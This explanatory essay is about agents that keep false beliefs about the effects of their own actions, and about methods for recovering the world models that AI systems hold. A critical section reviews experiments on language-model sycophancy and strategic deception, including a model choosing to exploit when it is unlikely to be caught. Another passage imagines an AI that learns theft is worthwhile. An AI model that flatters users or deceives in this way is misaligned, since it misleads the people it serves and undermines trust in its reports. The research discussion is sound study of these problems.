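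One example of a false belief in a steady state is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe expects a utility of 9 if it performs the ritual and 0 if it doesn't. In the true model, the sun rises either way. Both models predict a sunrise after the ritual, so ten thousand such sunrises are no evidence for one over the other. Skipping the ritual once would show which model is right, but the tribe is so certain of its own that it expects only to lose the sunrise and learn nothing new.

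The governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras makes the other kind of mistake. He is wrong about the action he chooses, so choosing it exposes the mistake. He thinks the bounty will reduce the snake population from 1 to 0, and he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed snakes to collect the money, so the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5. His model ruled out this result, so he switches to his fallback belief, which is the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

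The good outcome depends on two simplifications. Halpern and colleagues made the truth the governor's fallback belief, but a sudden glut of cobras isn't enough to show that people are breeding them. A governor with a different fallback might conclude that the bounty was too small and double it. The formal version also has no memory, so the cobra population returns to normal as soon as the bounty ends, whereas in the story the bred snakes had already escaped.

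American officials in 2025 were in a similar position to the governor, since their tariffs tested the assumption that exports would stay fixed. But a trade balance has many causes, and the formula didn't strictly rule out any of the later figures if other causes could have changed too, so an official who wanted to keep the formula never needed a fallback.

In the third example from Halpern and colleagues, randomness keeps an agent switching for ever between two choices, left and right. The agent is sure that one side pays off 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but it doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay off 50 per cent of the time. Suppose it currently favours the right. Each success there multiplies the odds that left is the better side by 2/3 (0.50/0.75), and each failure multiplies them by 2 (0.50/0.25). Successes and failures are equally common on average, and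 one of each raises the odds by a third. Eventually the agent switches to the left, where the same thing happens in reverse.

Under both of the agent's models, either side can succeed or fail, so it never observes anything the models rule out and never turns to its fallback beliefs. Switching sides doesn't lower its success rate here, because the two sides are equally good. Yet it always expects to succeed between 62.5 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on how sure it is of its favourite side, but succeeds only 50 per cent of the time.

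Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent reaches a steady state if the outside conditions don't vary and the true model is among those it could fall back on. Without randomness, any observation that changes the agent's beliefs eliminates at least one model, and there are only finitely many models. The agent can still end up with false beliefs; the tribe, for example, meets both conditions but keeps praying every morning.

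### Suspecting that something is missing

The agents so far are certain that the truth is among the models they currently take seriously, even if they have been wrong before. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent with *introspective unawareness*. It suspects that it has overlooked something but can't say what. For each action a, it guesses the probability ξ(a) that the result will be one it can't explain, and it guesses the value v* of the new outlook that would follow. It then values the action at

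ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (the action's value according to its present models).

This gives the tribe a possible reason to skip a morning. Suppose δ is 0.9. Performing the ritual every day is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping once and then resuming is worth 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81, if the tribe's model is right. If the tribe thinks that skipping has a 10 per cent chance of producing a surprise, and that the ritual has none, it will skip when

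0.1 · v* + 0.9 × 81 > 90,

that is, when v* is above 171. It would have to expect a discovery to leave it almost twice as well off as it is now. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the unknown becomes attractive only when the known options look poor, so a contented agent has little reason to test its beliefs. And since the agent can't describe what it might discover, it has little to base ξ and v* on.

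### Self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), a paper in economics, describes a similar situation between several people. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. But the beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. Suppose an agent always walks around a field because it believes the farmer would set his dog on it if it entered. The farmer would in fact let it pass, but nobody enters, so the agent never finds out. A *Nash equilibrium* requires each player's choice to be best given what the others would really do. Walking around the field doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent would do better to cross it.

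Fudenberg and Levine also presented theorems giving conditions under which the two kinds of equilibrium lead to the same outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) showed with a counterexample that one of these theorems was wrong.

In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine trace both to false beliefs about how people would respond to something that hasn't been tried. Such a belief survives if it favours the status quo, because no one tries the alternative. But a government that wrongly believes high inflation will lower unemployment tries the policy and discovers its mistake.

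In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's predictions about what it sees are right. *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, drops this requirement. It applies to agents whose models are misspecified, so that even the best of them may keep making wrong predictions. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, set out the definition in three steps:

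1. The agent has a range of models, one for each value of a parameter θ. Taking action a produces outcomes with true probabilities Q(y | a), while model θ predicts Q_θ(y | a).
2. With enough data, the agent settles on the model that best fits *the data its own actions produce*. The misfit for an action is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y Q(y | a) ln[Q(y | a)/Q_θ(y | a)], which is zero only if the prediction is exactly right.
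3. Action a is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best action according to a model that fits the data from a at least as well as any other model in the range. If several models tie, the agent may hold any mixture of them.

Take an agent that chooses between jumping from wet ground and walking round by the footbridge. It is willing to adjust its estimate θ of the success rate, but only between 0.90 and 1, because it can't conceive of a ditch this narrow being harder than that. The true rate is 0.40. If it always jumps, the misfit of each model is

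0.4 ln(0.4/θ) + 0.6 ln(0.6/(1 − θ)).

| θ | Misfit | Predicted value of jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.09 | 9.7 |

The value of θ that best fits the agent's experience is 0.90, the lowest it can consider. At 0.90, jumping is worth 7 and walking round is worth 6, so the agent keeps jumping. Jumping is therefore an equilibrium, even though the agent expects to fall one time in ten and actually falls six times in ten. Walking round isn't an equilibrium. An agent that always walks gets no data on jumping, so every θ from 0.90 to 1 fits equally well, and jumping is the better choice at all of these values.

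With a wider range that includes any θ from 0.10 to 1, an agent that jumps from wet ground learns the true rate of 0.40 and stops jumping. On dry ground, the wider range allows two equilibria. An agent that jumps learns that the rate is 0.95 and keeps jumping, while an agent that walks round can keep believing that the rate is 0.40. The second agent's range includes the true rate, so its problem is a lack of data, not misspecification.

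### An ideal reasoner that never looks

Even a very good reasoner that starts with an open mind may not escape this trap. *AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised version of such a reasoner. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a probability above zero, updates by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but many researchers have used it as a standard of perfect rationality.

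Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI can get stuck on almost any behaviour. AIXI's starting probabilities (its prior) favour environments with short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter choose a language that gives a high probability to a particular disaster. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let π be any behaviour that a program can produce, and let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of all environments. They construct a new environment ν, which works as follows:

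- As long as the agent follows π, ν produces exactly the observations and rewards that ξ predicts.
- From the first time the agent departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.

The new prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same things, so no observation can shift belief from one to the other. The probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε). If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it values the departure at no more than

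ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

If it expects more than ε from following π, it follows π.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that departing from the policy π leads to hell, so it will depart only if it expects π to bring less than 1 per cent of the highest possible reward. Suppose the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones, and π gets every third one right. The agent keeps following π and scores 33 per cent, although it could score 50 per cent by tossing a coin. If the task is to choose between slot machines, the agent can keep playing a poor one for ever.

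Leike and Hutter's agent gives the true environment a probability above zero, provided a program can simulate that environment. Its predictions about the rewards of its own behaviour converge to the truth, and only its beliefs about actions it never takes stay wrong.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind it should count as unnatural, but they don't know of a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that translating programs between the chosen language and a standard one take few extra bits. Their construction does fairly well by this measure. With ε = 0.01, running a standard program in the bad language takes 7 extra bits. The reverse translation needs a description of π, which is short if π is simple. The result shows that ideal reasoning isn't enough, but it doesn't establish how often real agents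 have such priors.

### The five-and-ten problem

Leike and Hutter's agent never tests its belief that the other action is bad. In the *five-and-ten problem*, the agent even proves that the other action is bad. *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and tries to get as much money as possible. It has the code for itself and for its simple universe, in which it receives whatever amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking 5 leads to x dollars and taking 10 leads to y dollars, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

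It would seem that no such proof could exist. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If one can prove that "P is provable" implies P, then one can prove P itself. The argument runs:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. An agent that searches for long enough will then find a proof of P, or of another statement that favours 5, and take 5.
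3. The universe pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, whatever follows it. So "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

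No step contains a mistake, and P is true in the logical sense of "if", but only because the agent doesn't take 10. The error comes when the agent uses P as an effect belief. It needs to know what would happen if it *did* take 10, which is that it would get 10. More thinking won't help, because a longer search leads it to the proof.

One might try to repair this by having the agent look for short proofs first. If it accepts any proof about what both choices lead to, it soon finds the obvious one that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. However, spurious proofs can also be short. *Embedded Agency* points out that one can replace the universe with another that provably behaves in the same way but is harder to predict. This makes the obvious proof longer but barely lengthens the spurious one, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

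Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. This avoids conditioning on an action with probability zero, which would make the probability of any result 0/0. But suppose a robot nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Turning right is then evidence of damage, so the robot expects bad results from it and keeps turning left. Damage is a common cause of the action and the bad results, as wet ground was in the walkers' log.

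A reader of the essays asked why they don't use Pearl's work on causality. His do-expression gives the right answer here. If we override the agent's choice and set it to 10, the agent gets 10. *Embedded Agency* anticipates this kind of reply. Someone looking at the problem from outside has already solved most of it by dividing the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world has to find that division itself, and the rest of the world may contain copies of it or people who can predict it.

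The remaining fix is *ε-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with at least a small probability. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* suggests making the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do next.

Random exploration can correct wrong beliefs if an action has the same effect whether the agent takes it rarely or regularly. It fails for an AI applying to be a security guard if the interviewer can read its program. A theft committed during rare random exploration might go unpunished, so exploration could teach the AI that stealing is worthwhile. But if its program made it steal regularly, the interviewer would see that and not hire it. The same problem arises with the farmer who widens his ditch only once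 the jumps become a habit.

People have no trouble with this choice, but the problem in *Embedded Agency* shows that nobody has yet described in general terms how they reason about actions they know they won't take. The paper doesn't predict that future machines will leave ten-dollar notes on the table.

### Do language models get stuck in this way?

Xu and colleagues apply Berk–Nash reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They claim that flattery, made-up facts and deception are "structural necessities" for systems with flawed world models, and that their experiments rule out explanations in which the system's world model is correct.

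Their central example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The system either agrees or corrects the user, and each answer earns a reward with some probability. The crucial assumption is that the system can't represent these two probabilities separately. If it believes that agreeing is rewarded with probability θ, it must believe that correcting is rewarded with probability 1 − θ. Suppose it agrees in a share s of cases, and the true probabilities are p_A for agreeing and p_C for correcting. The best-fitting belief is then

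θ* = s · p_A + (1 − s)(1 − p_C),

and the system agrees if θ* is above 0.5. Correcting pays better in every row of this table, but only in the last row does the system reliably end up doing it.

| True reward for agreeing | True reward for correcting | After only agreeing, it expects from correcting | After only correcting, it expects from agreeing | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
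| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Can switch back and forth for ever |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Corrects |

In general, the system is sure to become honest only if honesty is rewarded more than half the time and agreement less than half. This result follows from the assumption. The claim about language models depends on whether they have this limitation and whether the experiments could detect it.

Xu and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated user said something false, for example that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree with the user or correct them, then received a score of 0 or 1. The researchers told each model to maximise the score and showed it its last ten choices and scores, but didn't retrain it. They repeated the experiment ten times for each of 100 combinations of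 reward probabilities.

The results resembled the predictions. When only honesty earned a high reward, the models rarely agreed with the false statements, and when only agreement did, they nearly always agreed. When both earned high rewards, runs differed widely. When both earned low rewards, the models switched between them most often.

But much simpler explanations predict most of this too. Any system that learns from rewards will favour the only answer that is often rewarded. The switching could come from a rule with no world model that repeats an answer after a reward and changes it after a failure. This rule switches in 80 per cent of rounds if both answers are rewarded 20 per cent of the time, and in 20 per cent of rounds if both are rewarded 80 per cent of the time. A system can also get stuck on agreement without a flawed range of models. Even if it represents the two rewards separately,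 it can stay with an answer that is rewarded 70 per cent of the time if it has never tried the better one. Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that already knows both probabilities, so they don't separate the effects of a misspecified model from those of ignorance.

The second experiment tested what the paper calls strategic deception. A model could choose REPORT for a guaranteed 10 points, or EXPLOIT for 100 points if it wasn't caught and −100 if it was. EXPLOIT is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below 45 per cent. The researchers varied that chance from 0 to 100 per cent and gave the models three kinds of instructions. "Overconfident" models chose EXPLOIT almost every time, even when they were always caught. "Pessimistic" models almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. A third group, with a belief range of 10 to 60 per cent, chose it less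 often as the risk rose, but often still chose it when the risk was above 45 per cent.

The instructions gave the models their beliefs. They told the overconfident models to put the risk below 10 per cent and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignored its failures was following instructions. They also cast the overconfident model as a hacker and told the pessimistic one that safety was its highest priority, which is a goal. Because the instructions changed more than beliefs, the test can't cleanly separate a wrong belief about the effects of actions from a wrong goal.

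The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that instructions about a risk can outweigh 50 rounds of contrary feedback in these six models. They don't show that ordinary training gives language models beliefs that feedback can't change, let alone that such beliefs cause the models to flatter or deceive. All six are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, which may make better use of feedback.

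Xu and colleagues recommend designing systems that can't form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. This may be sensible for a few actions that are never acceptable. The drawback of using it as a general method is that it deliberately gives systems beliefs that experience can't correct, just as an agent that walks around every dry ditch never learns that it could cross one.

### Exploration and its limits

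An obvious remedy in all these cases is for the agent to experiment. If the tribe skipped one ritual, it would see the sun rise. For AIXI, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding an exploration method such as *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With Leike and Hutter's prior and ε = 0.01, the agent would pick something other than ν about once in a hundred draws. If this leads it to depart from π and it then receives any reward, it has permanently ruled out ν.

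Exploration is a strong answer when tests do little harm and the agent can recover from them, but it is slower than it sounds. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that jumps from dry ground succeed only 40 per cent of the time would need eight successes in a row before its estimate of the chance of success rose above 0.87. If it explores on one crossing in twenty, that takes about 160 crossings. It expects the first jump to score nearly 14 points less than the bridge, and even after four successes it expects the next one to score about 10 less. An agent that compares its options using its own beliefs wouldn't choose these jumps, so someone has to build the exploration in. On wet ground, where the agent is right to be cautious, the same rule makes it occasionally jump and land in the ditch for as long as it operates.

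Some tests can't be repeated or undone. Suppose the agent explores on one wet crossing in twenty, falls on 60 per cent of those, and one fall in ten cripples it. Its risk of being crippled is then 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.10, or 0.3 per cent, on each wet crossing, and 95 per cent over a thousand of them.

Leike and Hutter find the same difficulty in theory. BayesExp, an extended version of AIXI, explores enough that its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero, whatever its prior. To do this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, a situation it can't leave and where every action yields almost no reward, because no agent could do better from there.

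A Bayesian agent eventually acts as well as possible under any prior if it can always get from any situation back to any other and it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that wherever the agent can't always recover from its mistakes, some prior will make exploring look so dangerous that the agent never tries it.

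No rule for exploring can safely rid an agent of every mistaken fear, because some fears are justified. Two worlds could be identical as long as the agent stays on its side of a ditch, while jumping the ditch leads to a better life in one and kills the agent in the other. The agent's experience before jumping is the same in both, so any rule that makes it jump in the first world also makes it jump in the second. To do well in both, it needs evidence it can get without jumping that ditch, such as what happened to somebody else who jumped, or the result of a trial over a ditch too shallow to hurt it.

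## Measuring what AI systems believe about their actions

It is better to find out what an AI system believes about jumping before it falls into a ditch. If the system plans with a separate simulator, a tester can run the simulator on a jump from wet ground and compare the prediction with real jumps. Many current systems have no separate simulator. Their designers trained them to choose actions or continue text, and any assumptions they have about the effects of actions are somewhere among billions of numbers, so a tester has to infer those assumptions from the system's behavior.

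### Recovering a world model from choices

Some researchers have doubted that such systems need a world model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, since an agent can simply look at it and react. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent can't avoid learning a model if it is good at a wide range of long tasks. They make these assumptions:

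- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- Action a leads from state s to state s′ with a probability P that never changes.
- A compound goal is a list of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest list.
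- The agent doesn't choose at random. For every compound goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

Someone who knows how the agent would choose for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

One example is a jump from wet ground, where P is 0.40, over a ditch the agent can climb out of. The table shows the largest possible error.

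| Failure rate | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.10 |

An agent needs accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions to achieve long goals even occasionally. An agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent at depth 500 must encode the odds of a wet jump about as precisely as one that nearly matches the best achievable results at depth 50.

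The proof gives a procedure for calculating the estimate. Suppose a tester sets the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways. It can raise its left hand and then get across at most r times in 20 jumps from wet ground, or it can raise its right hand and then get across more than r times in those 20 jumps. The agent can't control how the jumps turn out, so it should choose the more likely result, and the hand it raises shows which one it chose.

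The tester repeats the question with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At the true rate of 0.40, the chance of at most 7 successes is 42 per cent and the chance of at most 8 is 60 per cent. An agent that knows the odds therefore raises its right hand up to r = 7 and its left hand from r = 8. A switch at r = 8 implies that the agent believes the success rate is between about 0.38 and 0.43, and more jumps would narrow this range. An agent with a failure rate above zero may pick the less likely result when the two chances are close, which makes the estimate less precise.

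The jumper that believes wetness makes no difference switches only at r = 19. At r = 12 it still raises its right hand, although the chance of more than 12 successes is only 2 per cent. A well-informed agent would reach the same compound goal 98 per cent of the time. The theorem ties success to accuracy by showing that, for every large error about an effect, there is a goal at which the error causes almost certain failure.

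The original theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real world, so a tester looking for mistaken beliefs needs a variation of it. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent does well *by the standards of its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. The tester can then infer from the jumper's switch at 19 that the jumper believes its success rate is between about 0.92 and 0.97. The tester still has to measure real jumps to find out that this belief is wrong. The new assumption is also strong, because an agent that has correct beliefs but is bad at working out probabilities would switch in the wrong place too.

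Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents trained in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, this world was tiny, and nobody can list the states in which a modern language model acts.

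### What choices leave open

The theorem doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent cares only about being on the far bank after its next move. Jumping is the only move that can get it there, so it jumps whether its chance of making it across is 0.95 or 0.05. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices may not narrow down the probabilities at all. Such an agent only has to rank its actions, so it needs even less than a value-equivalent model.

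Their proof concerns goals that the agent either reaches or misses. If a tester can vary the stakes, one-step choices do reveal beliefs. For example, if the agent values a crossing at 10 and a fall at −20, the tester might gradually raise the value of taking the footbridge. The agent switches from jumping to walking when that value reaches 30p − 20, where p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the jump succeeds. A switch at 8.5 means that p is 0.95. But the tester must already know how much the agent values a crossing and a fall.

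The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt had earlier studied agents that keep doing well when the world itself changes. They proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. Coping with these changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If puddles and soft ground always appear together, an agent can plan its jumps without knowing whether puddles soften the ground or soft ground collects puddles. But if somebody drains the puddles, the agent needs to know which is true to predict whether the ground will become firm.

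In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With these goals, the error for agents that don't randomize shrinks faster as the goals get longer. His version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. Three questions to an agent that knows the odds are enough to estimate the wet-ground success rate as closely as the series of questions about 20 jumps.

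| The agent can aim for | Their chances at P = 0.40 | It chooses | So P must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success or one failure | 0.40 and 0.60 | One failure | Below 0.50 |
| One success or two failures in a row | 0.40 and 0.36 | One success | Above 0.38 |
| Two successes in a row or three failures in a row | 0.16 and 0.22 | Three failures | Below 0.43 |

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't fully see their surroundings, but explains why this extension is weaker than it looks. The goals refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can reach one without noticing. There is also no penalty for taking too long, so the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice. Adding such a penalty might make the result false.

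In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any suboptimal agent that chooses actions based on its current state and goal, and any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is some long goal on which the agent fails more often than that. They therefore test one action in one situation at a time and certify only the pairs where the agent's choices fit the true probability. In one comparison at depth 100, this cut the guaranteed limit on error from 5.3 percentage points to 0.7. In a simulated maze of 625 cells, their agent took near-optimal routes to fetch a key and open a door when both were in certified places. On a similar errand with a pen and paper in uncertified places, it often got stuck in loops.

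The certificate requires the tester to already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine an agent's beliefs, which closely parallels Armstrong and Mindermann's result that it doesn't determine an agent's goals.

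### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Many AI systems learn to predict sequences instead of pursuing goals, so testers examine their predictions. Checking whether each prediction is correct can be misleading, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows with a version of the game Connect 4. The board has 7 columns, each 1,000 spaces high, and play continues until the board is full. Any column is a legal move until it fills up, so a program that ignores the board and names a column at random is right in more than 99 per cent of positions.

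For their main test, they generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each route into a list of directions such as "east, north, north". They then trained *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks through the streets. Each direction is an action, so learning the street map means learning where each action leads.

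By ordinary measures, the networks had learned the street map. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues then looked at pairs of different partial routes that had reached the same corner and had the same destination. Both routes in a pair can be continued in the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both.

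| Training routes | Score for treating the same place alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A perfect map would score 1. To test detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1 per cent of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes. The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wanderings. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others like flyovers. Adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a drawing much closer to Manhattan, so occasional slips don't explain the distortions.

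The network trained on altered distances and the one trained on random wanderings were the same size, so the difference between them came from the training routes. Random wanderings include many strange situations, while the other routes rarely leave the sensible path. The network trained on random wanderings also saw about three times as many routes, but variety is the more likely explanation. More routes of the sensible kind would teach a network little about strange situations, just as more dry summer jumps would not teach an agent about wet ground. The detour results also show that an incoherent map can be good enough, since the network that scored only 0.50 hardly ever got lost.

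Vafa and colleagues applied the test to language models using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 for treating two sets of clues alike when both allowed the same arrangements. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the score is weak evidence about current ones.

### The wrong law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a network by looking at how it extends a small amount of new information. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough.

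The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they found a meaningless one, and different portions of the data gave different formulas. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits. In the board game Othello, similar networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next instead of by where the pieces were. Such grouping is enough to predict a legal move but loses information that other tasks need.

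This difference matters once an agent does something new. A pattern fitted to a planet's past positions can predict its orbit if nothing disturbs it, but doesn't directly give the effect of firing a rocket at the planet. To predict that effect, the agent needs to know how forces change motion.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, initially random. The codes for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. Gravity depends on distance, so the network had little chance of finding the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the positions it trained on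 so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. It then predicted orbits well, by fitting ellipses as the astronomer Kepler had.

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position over a short interval depends only on its last two positions. When Liu and colleagues then gave the network only the most recent positions, it stopped fitting ellipses and began to represent Newtonian forces.

Liu and colleagues' results show that transformers can learn such laws, but not that an ordinary transformer will find the right law in an unfamiliar field. The researchers knew which law they were looking for, so they could tell when a shorter window had produced it. Someone testing a system that predicts the effects of economic policy, for example, doesn't know the correct law in advance.

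### Asking the system and watching it learn

A tester can also ask a language model what an action does. ACPBench, a set of questions that IBM researchers published in 2024, describes a situation and asks, for example, whether an action is possible or which facts it would change. The answers follow from the preconditions and effects in hand-written planning rules, so a program can generate the questions and check the responses. The original offers answers to choose from, while its 2025 successor, *ACPBench Hard*, requires open answers, such as a list of all the actions that are possible now. *ACPBench Hard* reported that, with few exceptions, the models tested scored below 65 per cent. That result is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would score, because they are far more capable than those of early 2025.

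According to the review *WMLLM* (2026), language models can predict the effects of a few actions well on benchmarks but are less reliable over long sequences unless they get additional structure or training. Another review, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), adds that standard training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions.

A correct answer doesn't show that a system relies on that knowledge when it acts. A system might say that wet grass is slippery and then plan a jump as if the grass were dry. Questions are most useful for finding knowledge the system lacks altogether.

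A tester can also put a system in an unfamiliar environment and see whether it learns what actions do there. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers gave a language model unlabelled records of actions and observations and asked it to infer what kind of world had produced them. It could recognise walls and floor, but it repeatedly mistook the marker showing the agent's position for a fixed object, such as a door or a goal. An agent that makes this mistake has missed the most basic effect of a move, which is to change the agent's own position.

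ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can discover what its actions do while playing an unfamiliar game. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model at the release scored 0.50 per cent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to connect every model to the games so that scores are comparable.

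On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model has in view. The model was the same in both tests, so most of its failures on the Standard harness can't have come from a fixed inability to learn what actions do. They probably had more to do with trouble keeping track of what it had already seen. The score is only indirect evidence about beliefs, because a system can win with a partly wrong idea of the game, or understand the game and plan badly.

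### Systematic and inconsistent errors

An agent with a fixed wrong belief should make the same mistake every time. Repeating a test many times can therefore provide a clue about the cause of a failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the difference between the system's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is called *incoherence*. On wet ground, where walking round is right, we can score a jump as 1 and a walk as 0.

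| Share of attempts in which the agent jumps | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The top row shows a jumper that is sure wetness doesn't matter, and the bottom row shows an agent that is usually right about this but sometimes loses track of the puddles.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were among the leading reasoning models of summer 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same problem, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the trend. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, but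 an agent can't use this method for actions that are irreversible.

A stable false belief therefore probably doesn't cause most of these models' errors on long tasks. But the method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it doesn't cover open-ended plans such as an economic policy, where a shared false assumption might do more damage.

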